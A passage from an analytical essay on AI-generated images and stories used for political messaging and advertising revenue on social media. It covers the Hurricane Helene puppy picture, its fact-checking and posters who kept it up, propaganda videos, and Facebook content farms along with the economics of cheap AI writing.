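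The creator of the AI-generated picture of a girl in a boat with a puppy is apparently unknown. PolitiFact (2024) found versions with different boats, clothes and puppy markings, as well as a malformed hand, so either someone generated the scene several times or others copied the idea. Captions linked the picture, which contains nothing about politics, to many conservatives' belief that the Biden administration had abandoned the storm's victims. Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy* quotes one caption that blamed government spending on "illegals".

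Tucker reported "hundreds of thousands" of shares in *Experts say photo widely shared on social media is fake*, but this local television report doesn't break the figure down by platform or version, so it is only a rough guide. Fact-checkers responded fairly quickly. PolitiFact lists an article in The Dispatch from 4 October, two days after the picture began to spread widely, and Full Fact published *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* (2024) on 9 October. X users also added a Community Note.

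Some people deleted their posts after the correction. OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024) names Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, among them. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, kept hers up. She had first written that the picture was "seared into my mind". After learning that it was fake, she wrote that she didn't know where it came from and "honestly, it doesn't matter". Xataka On's *Hurricane Helene Is Causing Serious Damage* quotes her as saying she kept it because it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain" people were living through.

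404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the 'Fuck It' Era of AI-Generated Slop* argues that for some people the picture "captures a vibe that is useful to them politically". If so, they use it as they might use a cartoon, to express a view and show which side they are on. Kremer's posts fit this only partly. Her first post suggests that she had believed the picture was real, and it is easier to defend a post after an embarrassing correction than to choose to post a known fake. She may also have meant that real children had suffered, which was true. Her case shows that someone can accept a correction and still leave the post up, but it is weaker evidence that people set out to spread pictures they know are fake.

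Other cases show that more clearly, because nobody could mistake the content for a recording. Kaddaoui's *Slopaganda Turns Stereotypes into Content* describes pro-Iranian videos in which AI-made Lego-style figures of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu appear in war scenes with rap music. Iranian state media and government accounts boosted them. The article also describes Danny Bones, an AI-generated rapper whom the British party Advance UK commissioned to produce material about immigration and national identity. Viewers may absorb the message of such videos even if they don't believe the events happened, as the experiments on warnings suggest.

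Propagandists and the right aren't the only ones who post known fakes. Rose mentions a New Zealand group opposed to AI data centres that posted an AI-generated picture of mountains that don't exist to show what the country stood to lose. The group's members presumably cared more about the slogan than about the picture, even though it was made with the technology they were protesting against.

None of this shows that AI made the puppy picture spread further than a photograph would have. Photographers took real pictures of the flood, and one of a crying child might have spread just as far. The generated picture had the advantage of combining a child, an animal and a disaster to fit the captions exactly, without anyone having to find such a scene.

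### How pages earn money

Many of the people behind these stories seem to want money more than influence. A typical Facebook post gives the start of a story and links to a longer version on another website, which earns money from adverts. Full Fact found such links under the Farage stories, next to adverts for products such as PDF readers. *Foreign-linked disinformation page targets NZ politics* (Lee, 2026) and *AI images of double-amputee MP spread by disinformation pages* (Driver, 2026) describe similar pages for audiences in New Zealand and Australia. The method also works with divisive news. Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* cites a report that found AI-made news sites funded by advertising networks were among the sources of falsehoods after the murders in Southport, England.

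Meta can also pay Facebook pages directly for their posts through its content monetisation programme, if they follow its rules for partners and content. Rose writes that Meta pays creators for stories like the one about Ardern and has started requiring them to label AI content. It is unclear whether the pages in these cases were paid, because Meta did not answer when Full Fact asked about the Farage pages. Direct payment would make reposts less important. The 2024 study of AI images on Facebook found that the feed sometimes showed them to people who didn't follow the pages, so a page might earn money from a picture that nobody shared.

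Cheap production changes which stories are worth posting. Ignoring other costs, a story that earns money through clicks pays for itself when:

$$\text{views} = \frac{\text{cost of the story}}{\text{click rate} \times \text{earnings per click}}$$

Based on cost estimates by Williams and colleagues, an article costs about $15 from a commercial content service and a tenth of a cent from Gemini. If one viewer in 100 clicks and each click earns one cent, the human-written article needs 150,000 views to cover its cost, and the AI-written one needs ten. Adverts, pictures and staff would raise both numbers, but an operator using AI can still afford thousands of failures for every success.

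Recent investigations suggest that operators post in large volumes. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) summarises a Belgian and Dutch investigation of more than 750 Facebook pages, many of them apparently run by a Vietnamese company called BeeUp. The pages had published almost a million posts in two years, or nearly two per page per day. Several posts went viral. Even if 1,000 had, that would be about one in every thousand, so someone who saw only the viral posts would greatly overestimate how well the pages could predict what their audiences liked.

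Many of the other pages are small. RNZ's *How fake NZ news pages are swamping Facebook with AI slop* (2026) describes one that posted dozens of items a week to nearly 5,000 followers and got dozens of likes and comments on its posts. Facebook seems to have removed the page within a day of the report, but many similar pages remained.

These pages also use methods other than pleasing an audience. The BeeUp investigation found false reports of the deaths of the Dutch king and the Belgian cyclist Eddy Merckx, which are unlikely to have confirmed what their admirers wanted to believe. In *Disinformation operation targets Chris Hipkins ahead of election*, the journalist Elmas (2026), who is not the researcher who studied r/RealOrAI, followed a page devoted to the leader of New Zealand's Labour Party. The page announced that his fiancée had given birth to twins, and an hour later that she was seriously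 ill. In August it reported his death, and later it showed him on the cover of TIME magazine. Some of its posts got thousands of views. Its audience was clearly people interested in Hipkins, but its operators seem to have tried joy, fear and grief in turn to see what people would click on.

Lead Stories was already writing about such networks in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and people can write stories about kind celebrities without a language model. AI lets the operators produce far more of these stories, each with a new picture. Only the operators' click records could show whether readers like the AI versions better than the old ones.
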